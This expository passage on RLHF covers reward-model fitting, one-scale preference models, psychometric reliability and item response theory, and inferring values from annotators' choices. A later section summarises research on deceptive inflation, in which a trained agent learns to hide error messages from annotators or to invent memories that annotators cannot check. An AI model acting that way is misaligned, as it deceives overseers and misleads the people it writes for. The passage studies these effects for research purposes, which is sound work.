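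The standard way to train a reward model is to fit this formula by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Write $y_i^+$ for the letter that an annotator chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the one they rejected. The probability of that label under the model is $\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

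$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

This is the usual reward-model loss. The loss on a label is 0.69 if the model gave the two letters equal scores, 0.29 if it gave the chosen letter a 75% chance, and 1.39 if it gave that letter only 25%. If A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1.10 higher than B's.

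Few letters get 100 comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models were compared over 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare each response only once. If each letter's score could be set independently and letter A won its only comparison, widening the gap between A's score and its rival's would always reduce the loss, so the gap would grow without limit. The reward model avoids this by computing scores from features of the text, so that similar letters get similar scores and the model can combine evidence from thousands of single comparisons. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network can recover the true choice probabilities in this way as labels accumulate, provided that the true reward is smooth enough and the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold.

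They also argue that developers don't need Bradley-Terry, because picking the best response requires only the right order, which an ordinary classifier trained to predict winners can supply. The right order is enough when a system picks from a set of finished letters, but not for reinforcement learning, which maximises an average. The earlier example of squared scores showed that two rewards can rank every letter identically and still favour different policies.

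### When one scale does not fit

A developer who puts every letter on a single scale is committed to predictions that can turn out wrong. Suppose letter A beats letter B 75% of the time, and B beats letter C 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the gaps add up and the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, the two gaps of 0.674 add up to 1.349, which corresponds to 91%.

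Now suppose that annotators choose A over C only 60% of the time. No set of three Bradley-Terry scores can produce these shares. Thurstone's general law allows some letters to be more ambiguous than others, but with independent impressions it still predicts at least 75%. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation, even with only ten comparisons. If the true share were 90%, A would win six or fewer of the ten only about 1% of the time.

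The most likely explanation is that annotators are judging more than one quality. A and B may differ mainly in warmth, and B and C mainly in tact, while comparing A with C means weighing a warm letter against one with some other merit, such as a well-chosen memory of the dead man. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone (1929) held that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object. He compared describing a person with one number to describing a table by counting its legs. He also warned that the law might fail for a group split by prejudices for or against particular elements of an item.

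A training run does not flag any of this. It finds the best-fitting scores for A, B and C however badly they fit, and the reward model reproduces that compromise as if it were a measurement. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) concludes more generally that if the data violate the model's assumptions, its predictions cannot be trusted.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test for a family of one-scale models that includes Thurstone's and Bradley-Terry. The test splits each pair's comparisons in half, fits scores to one half, and measures how far the shares in the other half depart from those the scores predict. They reject the model if the departure is larger than in 95% of datasets simulated from it.

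Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from the chatbot leaderboard, splitting the data at random many times. With a handful of the most frequently compared chatbots, about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold, so one scale fitted well. With 21 chatbots, about 60% exceeded it. Part of the increase may come from the test itself, which in theory detects smaller departures from a single scale when more items are compared. They also recorded which answer voters saw first, and a one-scale model cannot represent a preference for the first answer. Still, the result casts doubt on treating a single scale as a harmless summary of the votes.

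### What the scores mean

Even when a scale fits the data, its zero is arbitrary, because the model uses only the differences between scores. Annotators normally compare responses to the same request, so the zero can differ from one request to another. A condolence letter that scores 7 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 5.

The unit is also arbitrary and depends on how consistent the annotators are. For the same two letters, the gap is 1.10 if alert annotators choose the warmer one 75% of the time, but 0.41 if tired annotators choose it 60% of the time. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model stays the same, the smaller gap pushes the policy less strongly towards warmth.

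A large gap therefore shows that people can easily tell which item is better, not necessarily that the difference matters. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a letter to a copy with a doubled comma, while 70% prefer a comforting letter to a merely polite one. The gaps are 2.94 and 0.85, so removing the comma raises the reward more than three times as much as adding comfort. The utilities in the previous section came from gambles, which do show how much someone cares. Comparison shares can replace those utilities only if people agree most about the differences that matter most to them.

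Ratings raise a related difficulty. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens distinguished four types of scale by what their numbers convey.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Only which category an item belongs to | 1 for a formal letter, 2 for an informal one |
| Ordinal | Order | Ratings of warmth from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | Order and the size of gaps | Temperature in °F |
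| Ratio | Order, gaps and ratios | Number of words |

A letter rated 4 need not be twice as warm as one rated 2. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same two letters would get 3 and 1, a ratio of three instead of two. The step from 1 to 2 may also be much larger than the step from 4 to 5. Anyone who averages ratings treats these steps as equal, which can be a reasonable approximation but needs checking.

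Sometimes a developer still has to decide how many times more one rating counts than another. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check AI-written answers to veterinary questions. Experts rated how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). To combine claims into one score, Kartáč and colleagues raised each rating to the power of 2.426. They chose the exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, the claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A rating of 4 then counts about 5.4 times as much as a rating of 2. This ratio reflects a decision about how much worse one harm is than another, not a measurement. Kartáč and colleagues did test other exponents between 1 and 3, and found that these only slightly changed how well automatic graders matched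 the experts.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality it is meant to measure. A script that counts the words in a letter is perfectly reliable because it gives the same answer every time, but it has almost no validity as a measure of the letter's warmth.

Classical test theory, the oldest branch of psychometrics, treats a rating as a stable part plus random error:

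$$X = T + E, \qquad R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

The reliability $R$ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between the letters. If $R$ is 0.3, 70% of the variation is noise.

Averaging the ratings of $k$ annotators divides the error variance by $k$, as long as their errors are independent, and leaves the stable part alone. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, follows directly:

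$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, four annotators give 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63, and twenty give 6/6.7, or about 0.90.

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) checked the formula on a well-known set of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.59, while the average of thirteen had 0.95. They then repeated the exercise twice with new raters and compared the averages from the two runs. Agreement rose from 0.57 with one rater to 0.94 with thirteen, and the formula predicted the whole curve closely from two ratings per pair. They recommend reporting both reliability figures, because the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the figure for the average describes the data people use. They knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes on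 yes-or-no labels, which is the form that preference data usually take.

Unreliability also limits validity. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the correlation between a measurement and the true quality cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, $\sqrt{R}$. With a reliability of 0.3, even an otherwise perfect measure of warmth correlates with true warmth at only 0.55.

Averaging does not remove errors that annotators share. Suppose they all give an extra point to long letters. The average of twenty ratings contains the same extra point as a single rating, and because the point recurs, the formula includes it in $T$. A shared bias can therefore make ratings look more reliable. The table compares two cases at the single-rater reliability of 0.3. In the first, all of the stable variation is true quality, while in the second, a third of it comes from a shared liking for length that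 is unrelated to quality.

| Annotators | Reliability | Correlation with quality, no shared bias | Correlation with quality, shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

When annotators share a bias, the correlation never rises above 0.82, however many annotators the developer hires. The reliability column is the same in both cases, so developers can't detect the problem from it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found systematic inconsistency in two preference datasets. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, they argue that developers should settle whether labels express preferences at all before asking how to combine them.

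### Separating the item from the annotator

If two strict annotators rate one letter and two lenient annotators rate another, the second letter may get a higher average only because its annotators were lenient. Item response theory, a family of models that grew out of educational testing, estimates each annotator's strictness separately from the quality of the letter.

The basic version concerns a question with two answers. In an exam, the chance that a student answers correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. For letters, imagine that annotators answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is this letter polite?" and "Would this letter comfort a widow?". The chance of a yes for letter $n$ on question $i$ is

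$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i (q_n - \delta_i)}}$$

Here $q_n$ is the letter's quality, $\delta_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates better letters from worse ones. Politeness is an easy question, which most letters pass, and comfort is a hard one. With a discrimination of 2, a letter one unit above the difficulty gets a yes 88% of the time and a letter one unit below gets one 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so each answer is much weaker evidence of the letter's quality.

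The Danish statistician Georg Rasch gave every question the same discrimination. With $a_i = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a letter competing against a question instead of another letter. In 1989 Michael Linacre extended the approach to graded ratings and differing raters, in the many-facet Rasch model:

$$\log \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = q_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

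The left side is the log-odds that annotator $j$ gives letter $n$ the rating $k$ on question $i$ rather than the rating one step lower. The new terms are the annotator's severity, $\alpha_j$, and a threshold for each step of the scale, $\tau_k$. Suppose the other terms add up to 1 for the step from 3 to 4. A lenient annotator with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 2 and is about seven times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. A strict one with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either. Once the model has estimated both severities, it can place letters on a common scale regardless of who rated them, if enough letters shared annotators.

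Comparisons avoid this problem because an annotator's strictness lowers both letters' scores equally and cancels out. This is a reason to use them in RLHF, but they don't correct for differences in what annotators value.

Kartáč and colleagues used a version of the model on their harm ratings. Three experts rated each claim, at least one of them a practising vet. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.467 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. There was a single question, so the model needed no difficulty term, but each expert had their own thresholds:

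$$\log \frac{P_a(k)}{P_a(k-1)} = q_n - \tau_{a,k}$$

The thresholds differed substantially between experts, and they were in the right order for all but one expert. Statistics comparing each expert's ratings with the model's predictions were all close to their expected value. Kartáč and colleagues concluded that the experts disagreed mostly because they used the scale differently, not because they rated carelessly. The researchers therefore replaced plain averages with the rating expected from an expert with average thresholds.

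The reported reliability is 0.76 for claims and 0.99 for annotators. The 0.99 means that the model distinguishes stricter experts from more lenient ones almost perfectly, not that their ratings are 99% reliable. The 0.76 applies to the harm scores, so their correlation with true harm potential can be at most 0.87, the square root of 0.76.

The instructions to the experts also show how much a score can depend on context. On its own, the claim that the highest dose tested was 8 mg/kg should get a 1, because it only describes a study. If the same list says that no dose had adverse effects, the claim should get a 4, because a vet could read the two together as a safety limit. The quality $q_n$ therefore describes a claim within its list, and may change if a developer moves the claim to another list.

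Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as a fault to repair in the questions, the raters or the concept. Other item response theorists would more readily add a parameter, such as a separate discrimination for each question. Keeping discrimination equal has the practical advantage that the harder of two questions is harder for every letter, whereas with unequal discrimination the order can depend on the letter. However, researchers may have to discard informative questions to keep it equal. Item response theory can also supply a training reward directly, and errors in the fitted scale then affect what the policy learns.

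### Checks before using a scale

Before anyone relied on a warmth scale, a psychometrician would check whether it measures one thing, whether it does so consistently, and whether that thing is warmth. Answering each question requires data that a preference dataset may lack.

| Check | Data it requires | Available in a usual preference dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted shares match choices on new pairs | Labels kept out of training | Yes |
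| One scale fits all the letters | Repeated comparisons of the same pairs | Rarely |
| Annotators agree with each other, and with themselves later | Several labels per pair, some from the same person | Sometimes, for a small subset |
| Rating steps are in the right order | Graded ratings | Only if developers keep the grades |
| Severity is stable | Ratings with annotators' identities and dates | Rarely |
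| The scale works the same way for different groups | Annotators' backgrounds | Rarely |
| Scores track the intended quality | Evidence from outside the dataset | No |

Researchers should check that a question's answers form an ordered scale, even when raters agree. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. The models agreed well on the question about violence, with an alpha of 0.758, but the thresholds between its five answers were out of order, so the answers did not work as five rising steps. Human ratings had earlier shown the same problem on a question about genocide, and the dataset's creators merged its five answers into two.

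A rater's severity can change during the work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends monitoring raters for this drift. The standard many-facet model cannot represent drift because, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out, it assumes that a rater's severity stays the same whatever they are rating and whatever they rated before. An annotator who has grown harsher by the fortieth letter violates that assumption. Researchers can look for signs of misfit by comparing the model's predicted ratings with the actual ones. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this and other diagnostics to human and AI ratings of summaries.

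The one check that preference datasets readily permit is to compare a reward model's predicted probabilities with how often annotators make each choice, but this can't show whether annotators would disagree about a given pair. Suppose the model gives the letter it favours a 75% chance in each of 1,000 new pairs, and annotators choose that letter in 750 of them. The prediction is right on average, but annotators might split three to one on every pair, or they might unanimously choose the favoured letter in 750 pairs and unanimously reject it in the other 250. One label per pair can't distinguish these cases. Asking one annotator to rank several letters yields more comparisons, but a single ranking can't contain a cycle, so it can't show that one scale is inadequate.

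Developers could run most of the other checks without relabelling everything. The hate speech dataset that Sachdeva and Boudol used contains 50,070 comments, but its creators based the scale on 70 of them, each with more than 200 sets of ratings. A developer could likewise have many annotators judge a few dozen condolence letters, record who the annotators are, and bring some of them back a month later to judge the letters again. To test validity, the developer would also have to ask bereaved people which letters had comforted them and compare their answers with the scores.

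## Inferring what people value from their choices

A scale can predict annotators' choices perfectly and still misrepresent what they value, because choices also depend on beliefs and mistakes. Even if every annotator has stable, complete preferences, so that each letter has a definite value to them, a developer needs an assumption about how values lead to choices to recover those values from labels.

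### Boltzmann rationality

The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. People tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in value grows. If $G(A)$ is the value of letter A to the annotator, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

The rationality parameter $\eta$ sets how reliably the annotator picks the better letter. If A is worth 1 more than B, the annotator chooses A 50% of the time when $\eta$ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. When $\eta$ is negative, the annotator tends to choose the worse letter. Setting $\eta$ to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula, but the scores now stand for what a person values.

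The choices depend only on the product of $\eta$ and the gap, so a careful annotator with a mild preference ($\eta = 3$, gap 1) behaves exactly like a careless one with a strong preference ($\eta = 1$, gap 3).

If the assumption holds and the developer knows $\eta$, inference works well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a result by Joar Skalse and co-workers that, when annotators see everything the agent did, enough comparisons determine the return of every course of behaviour, up to a harmless constant. The developer inverts the formula, so if annotators choose one option over another 73% of the time and $\eta$ is 1, the chosen option's return is higher by 1.

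The Boltzmann model's weak point is its assumption that people make mistakes at random, when many human mistakes lean in one direction. Suppose tired annotators skim, take length as a sign of care, and choose the longer of two equally warm letters 73% of the time. The formula then gives the longer letter 1 extra point of value, and more labels won't correct this or any other bias that the annotators share.

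### A planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Even when the person acts rationally, several reward functions fit the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a state-dependent potential, the kind of shaping described earlier. This ambiguity does little harm while the environment stays the same.

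A much worse ambiguity appears once the person might be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns any reward into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

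Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation cannot help. Even then, every reward function $R$ fits the policy, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$.

Take an annotator who always chooses the warmer of two letters. At least three explanations fit:

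| Planner | Reward | Predicted choice | Letters that maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the higher reward | 1 for the warmer letter, 0 for the colder | Warmer | Warm |
| Chooses the lower reward | −1 for the warmer letter, 0 for the colder | Warmer | Cold |
| Ignores reward and chooses the warmer letter | 0 for both | Warmer | Any |

The explanations predict the same choices by the annotator but have different implications for what an agent should write. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and co-workers to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward that fits the data and under which the agent falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

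Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the obvious remedy, Occam's razor, fails. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Scientists rely on it when they draw a smooth curve through a set of points that infinitely many other curves also fit. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has four steps and uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, as its measure of simplicity.

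1. Any pair that fits the data also yields the policy, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
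3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs. If $-p$ does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative, then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$ and is almost equally simple.
4. The true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also records which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The true pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias, and why the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

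The first three steps are proved for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture supported by examples. But the third step alone shows that the remedy fails, because it leaves the true reward and its exact opposite almost tied.

Knowing how the person's mind works isn't enough to tell what they value either. In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong describes a simple agent whose whole program is known. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, or it may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it to do so. It may also be fully rational and want to press whichever button the switch selects. Similarly, when a reserved man writes an effusive letter after two glasses of wine, the wine may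 have overridden his wishes, freed him to act on them, or changed them.

In a note on Armstrong's version of the theorem, an editor points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to other ways machine learning favours simple models. An argument similar to the theorem's would apply to physics, where one can divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in many equally short ways. Physicists can tolerate some of this ambiguity because the rival divisions predict the same events, but a developer who plans to maximise the inferred reward can't, since the agent will do things the person never did.

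### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann don't regard the problem as hopeless. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope a few of these assumptions, combined with data, will be enough.

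Developers who use RLHF already make one such assumption, that $\eta$ is positive, so people choose what they prefer more often than not. Few people would dispute this assumption, which rules out the second and third rows of the table.

Assuming that people are reasonable and usually choose what they prefer doesn't establish what the tired annotators value. They may value length, or they may value only warmth and misjudge it when they skim. Both explanations fit the assumption and predict the same labels. To decide between them, the developer needs a more specific assumption, for example that choices made after slow reading are closer to what people value.

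Tasks with a known reward can supply such assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using these tasks to learn how behaviour relates to reward, and cites earlier work that used them to estimate people's rationality parameter. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach that economists have used in tennis. They set the server's reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which let them infer what professional players believed about how their serving strategy affected their chances of winning.

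A developer could do the same with letters. Annotators might compare a letter with a longer copy that misspells the dead man's name. If they often chose the longer copy, the developer could estimate the bias towards length and subtract it from other comparisons. This is a practical way to correct for skimming, but it assumes that people make the same mistakes on easy pairs as on hard ones. It also needs pairs with an undisputed answer, which are hard to find when annotators are judging warmth. Modest assumptions can therefore exclude absurd rewards, but distinguishing a taste from a bias takes detailed knowledge of the annotators.

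### Judging results or decisions

When annotators compare parts of a longer task, the developer also has to assume what they are comparing. The most common assumption is partial return, the sum of the rewards within the part they saw. An alternative is regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. If chance plays no role, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$ is

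$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\textstyle\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big]$$

As before, $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. The bracket contains the rewards already collected plus the best return the agent can still achieve.

Suppose a delivery van is four moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, arriving adds 50, and collecting a coin off the route adds 1. The best possible return is 50 − 4 = 46. An annotator compares two three-move segments.

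| Segment | Partial return | Moves left | Best final total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives away and takes the coin | −2 | 5 | 43 | 3 |
| Drives towards the destination | −3 | 1 | 46 | 0 |

With $\eta = 1$, an annotator who judges by partial return chooses the first segment 73% of the time, while one who judges by regret chooses it 5% of the time, even though both want the same thing from the van. A developer who assumes partial return when annotators judge by regret would conclude that driving towards the destination is valuable in itself.

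The partial return and regret models agree about a finished condolence letter, because nothing remains to be done. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that most RLHF for language models involves single responses of this kind. The distinction matters when annotators judge part of a long task, such as an agent's first hour of work on a program. Knox and others had earlier found that regret described people's choices better than partial return and led to better learned rewards.

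### Teaching annotators to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit a given model. They taught participants a delivery game similar to the example, including the value of every object, and then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate which path was better under each model.

In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed each path's partial return or regret. In another, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised with feedback. A third version trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a spaceship game. The last intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" These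 later experiments had only nine or ten people per group, each judging about 50 pairs.

The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended model.

| Intervention | Intended model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
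| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

People's choices were already closer to the regret model without any intervention, which left less room to move them towards it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue also explains why regret training failed in the new game, since participants trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return.

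The researchers also fitted rewards to the labels and tested the resulting policies. In most cases, the influenced labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control labels, but not when people were trained on partial return in the same game. Most of the paired paths had the same length, so adding a constant to the reward for every move would leave most of the comparisons unchanged. Yet that constant can determine whether the van hurries to its destination or drives around for ever. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early.

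Poor attention or comprehension led the researchers to exclude 19 of 49 participants in the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment on questions. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That description is reasonable for the game, because everyone had learned the same point values, but the trained participants were no longer answering a question about preference. The partial-return group had to say which path had the highest "score so far", which only requires arithmetic. When asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, they averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale,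 compared with 6.3 for the equivalent question in the regret group. Many of their labels therefore followed a rule that they only partly accepted.

Nobody can give annotators the correct point values for condolence letters beforehand. A developer can legitimately teach them to judge the whole letter instead of its opening, just as a nurse teaches a patient to use a pain scale. But if the training also teaches them that endearments count as warmth, the labels will reflect the developer's idea of warmth. The developer could check for this by showing annotators letters from the trained agent and asking, in ordinary words and without mentioning the rule, whether they prefer them.

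### When annotators see only part of the behaviour

So far annotators have seen everything that they judge. Suppose instead that the agent writes from the sender's notes about the dead man, while annotators see only the letter. They value a letter with a genuine memory at 4, a plain letter at 0 and a letter with an invented memory at −6. If they think that a memory they read is 90% likely to be genuine, they value the letter at

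$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (-6) = 3$$

The annotators tend to prefer a letter that includes a memory to a plain one. They would choose the plain letter only if they thought memories were less than 60% likely to be genuine. An agent trained on these labels learns to invent a memory when the notes contain none.

Lang and colleagues model annotators who choose according to the return they expect, given what they can see. Standard RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best. They proved that if the trained policy looks best but isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, it looks better than the truly best policy partly because annotators overestimate its return more. In overjustification, annotators underestimate its return less, but its true return is lower. The theorem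 assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observations.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and annotators judge its work by reading a log. If the annotators aren't suspicious enough of a clean log, the agent learns to hide its error messages. If they are too suspicious, it learns to fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. An agent writing a condolence letter might cite the sender's notes after every memory, which would reassure an annotator but make the letter seem cold to the widow receiving it.

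Lang and colleagues then asked what a developer could recover by knowing the annotators' beliefs. In the letter example, a developer who ignores these beliefs gives genuine and invented memories 3 points each. One who knows about the 90% can write $0.9g + 0.1v = 3$, where $g$ and $v$ are the values of genuine and invented memories. This equation isn't enough to determine the values, even though the beliefs are known exactly. The true values, 4 and −6, satisfy it, but so do 2 and 12, which would make inventing memories the best thing to do.

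Comparing annotators with different beliefs can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a second group has the same preferences but thinks memories are only 50% likely to be genuine, and so values the letter at −1. That gives $0.5g + 0.5v = -1$, and the two equations have only one solution, $g = 4$ and $v = -6$.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four simulated versions of the software task. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that accounted for annotators' beliefs found it in three of them. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. The simulated annotators followed the assumed model exactly, so the test shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Lang and colleagues also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns if no ambiguity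 remains.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling which features people believe an AI's behaviour has, since real annotators don't assign probabilities to every possible history. In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could attribute their approval to the grasp they thought they saw.

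In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates four stories that contain different mixtures of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her four ratings are enough to work out how much she likes each feature. In another, a person rates pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that they don't notice. Their ratings then contain no information about how they value such flaws, so even a reward function that favours flaws fits the data. Adding a piece of code with a flaw that they do notice solves the problem, even though they still miss the first one.

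This result is encouraging because annotators don't have to be right about everything. But the developer has to know what the annotators believed, which may be as hard to find out as what they wanted. Lang and Forré propose using the internal features of large AI models to represent people's beliefs, without requiring an exact list of the concepts people use. They have not yet tested this.

Annotators may also hold false beliefs about what the agent can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues give an example in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), where a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for an expert driver, but a clumsy agent trained to prefer it may drive over the edge. They argue that annotators should judge each action by how the agent is likely to perform after training, instead of assuming it will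 act perfectly.

They also bounded the damage from an annotator's mistaken belief. In a simple setting with noiseless choices, if an annotator misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 point can reduce the policy's value by up to 10 points. In simulations on a grid with cliffs, an agent that moved at random half the time averaged −7.36 when the simulated annotator knew this, and −8.45 when the annotator assumed perfect control. But accurate beliefs did not always help. When the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, it scored 3.11 if the annotator assumed perfect control and 1.47 if the annotator knew about the random moves.

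To test the idea, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 138 after quality checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. All then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the videos probably changed what people expected of the car more than what they wanted from it, and a developer who ignored the change in expectations would infer different values from the two groups.

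Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative examples of the agent's current behaviour. They consider it manipulation for a developer to hide the agent's failures, because selectively chosen examples could push the labels in any direction.

### Agents that stay uncertain about the reward

In RLHF, the agent treats the fitted reward as settled. An assistance game instead makes uncertainty about the reward part of the agent's task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a version in which a human and a robot take turns acting towards the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

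Uncertainty about what a person wants gives the agent a reason to ask questions. Suppose it is drafting a letter and thinks the sender is equally likely to want a warm style or a restrained one. The right style is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −10, and asking subtracts 1. Guessing is worth 0 on average and asking is worth 9, so the agent asks. Once it is more than 95% sure of the style, guessing is better. An agent that simply maximised a fitted reward would have no such reason to ask.

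People can also choose actions that teach the agent. If an agent is drafting a letter, the sender might correct one overfamiliar phrase early on, knowing that the agent will apply the correction to the rest. To learn from this, the agent has to know how the sender's behaviour depends on what they want, because a correction is weaker evidence if the sender corrects everything.

Finding good strategies for both the human and the assistant is difficult. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the human and the assistant approach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best joint strategy's value. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows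 a suitable algorithm, which a grieving family is unlikely to do.

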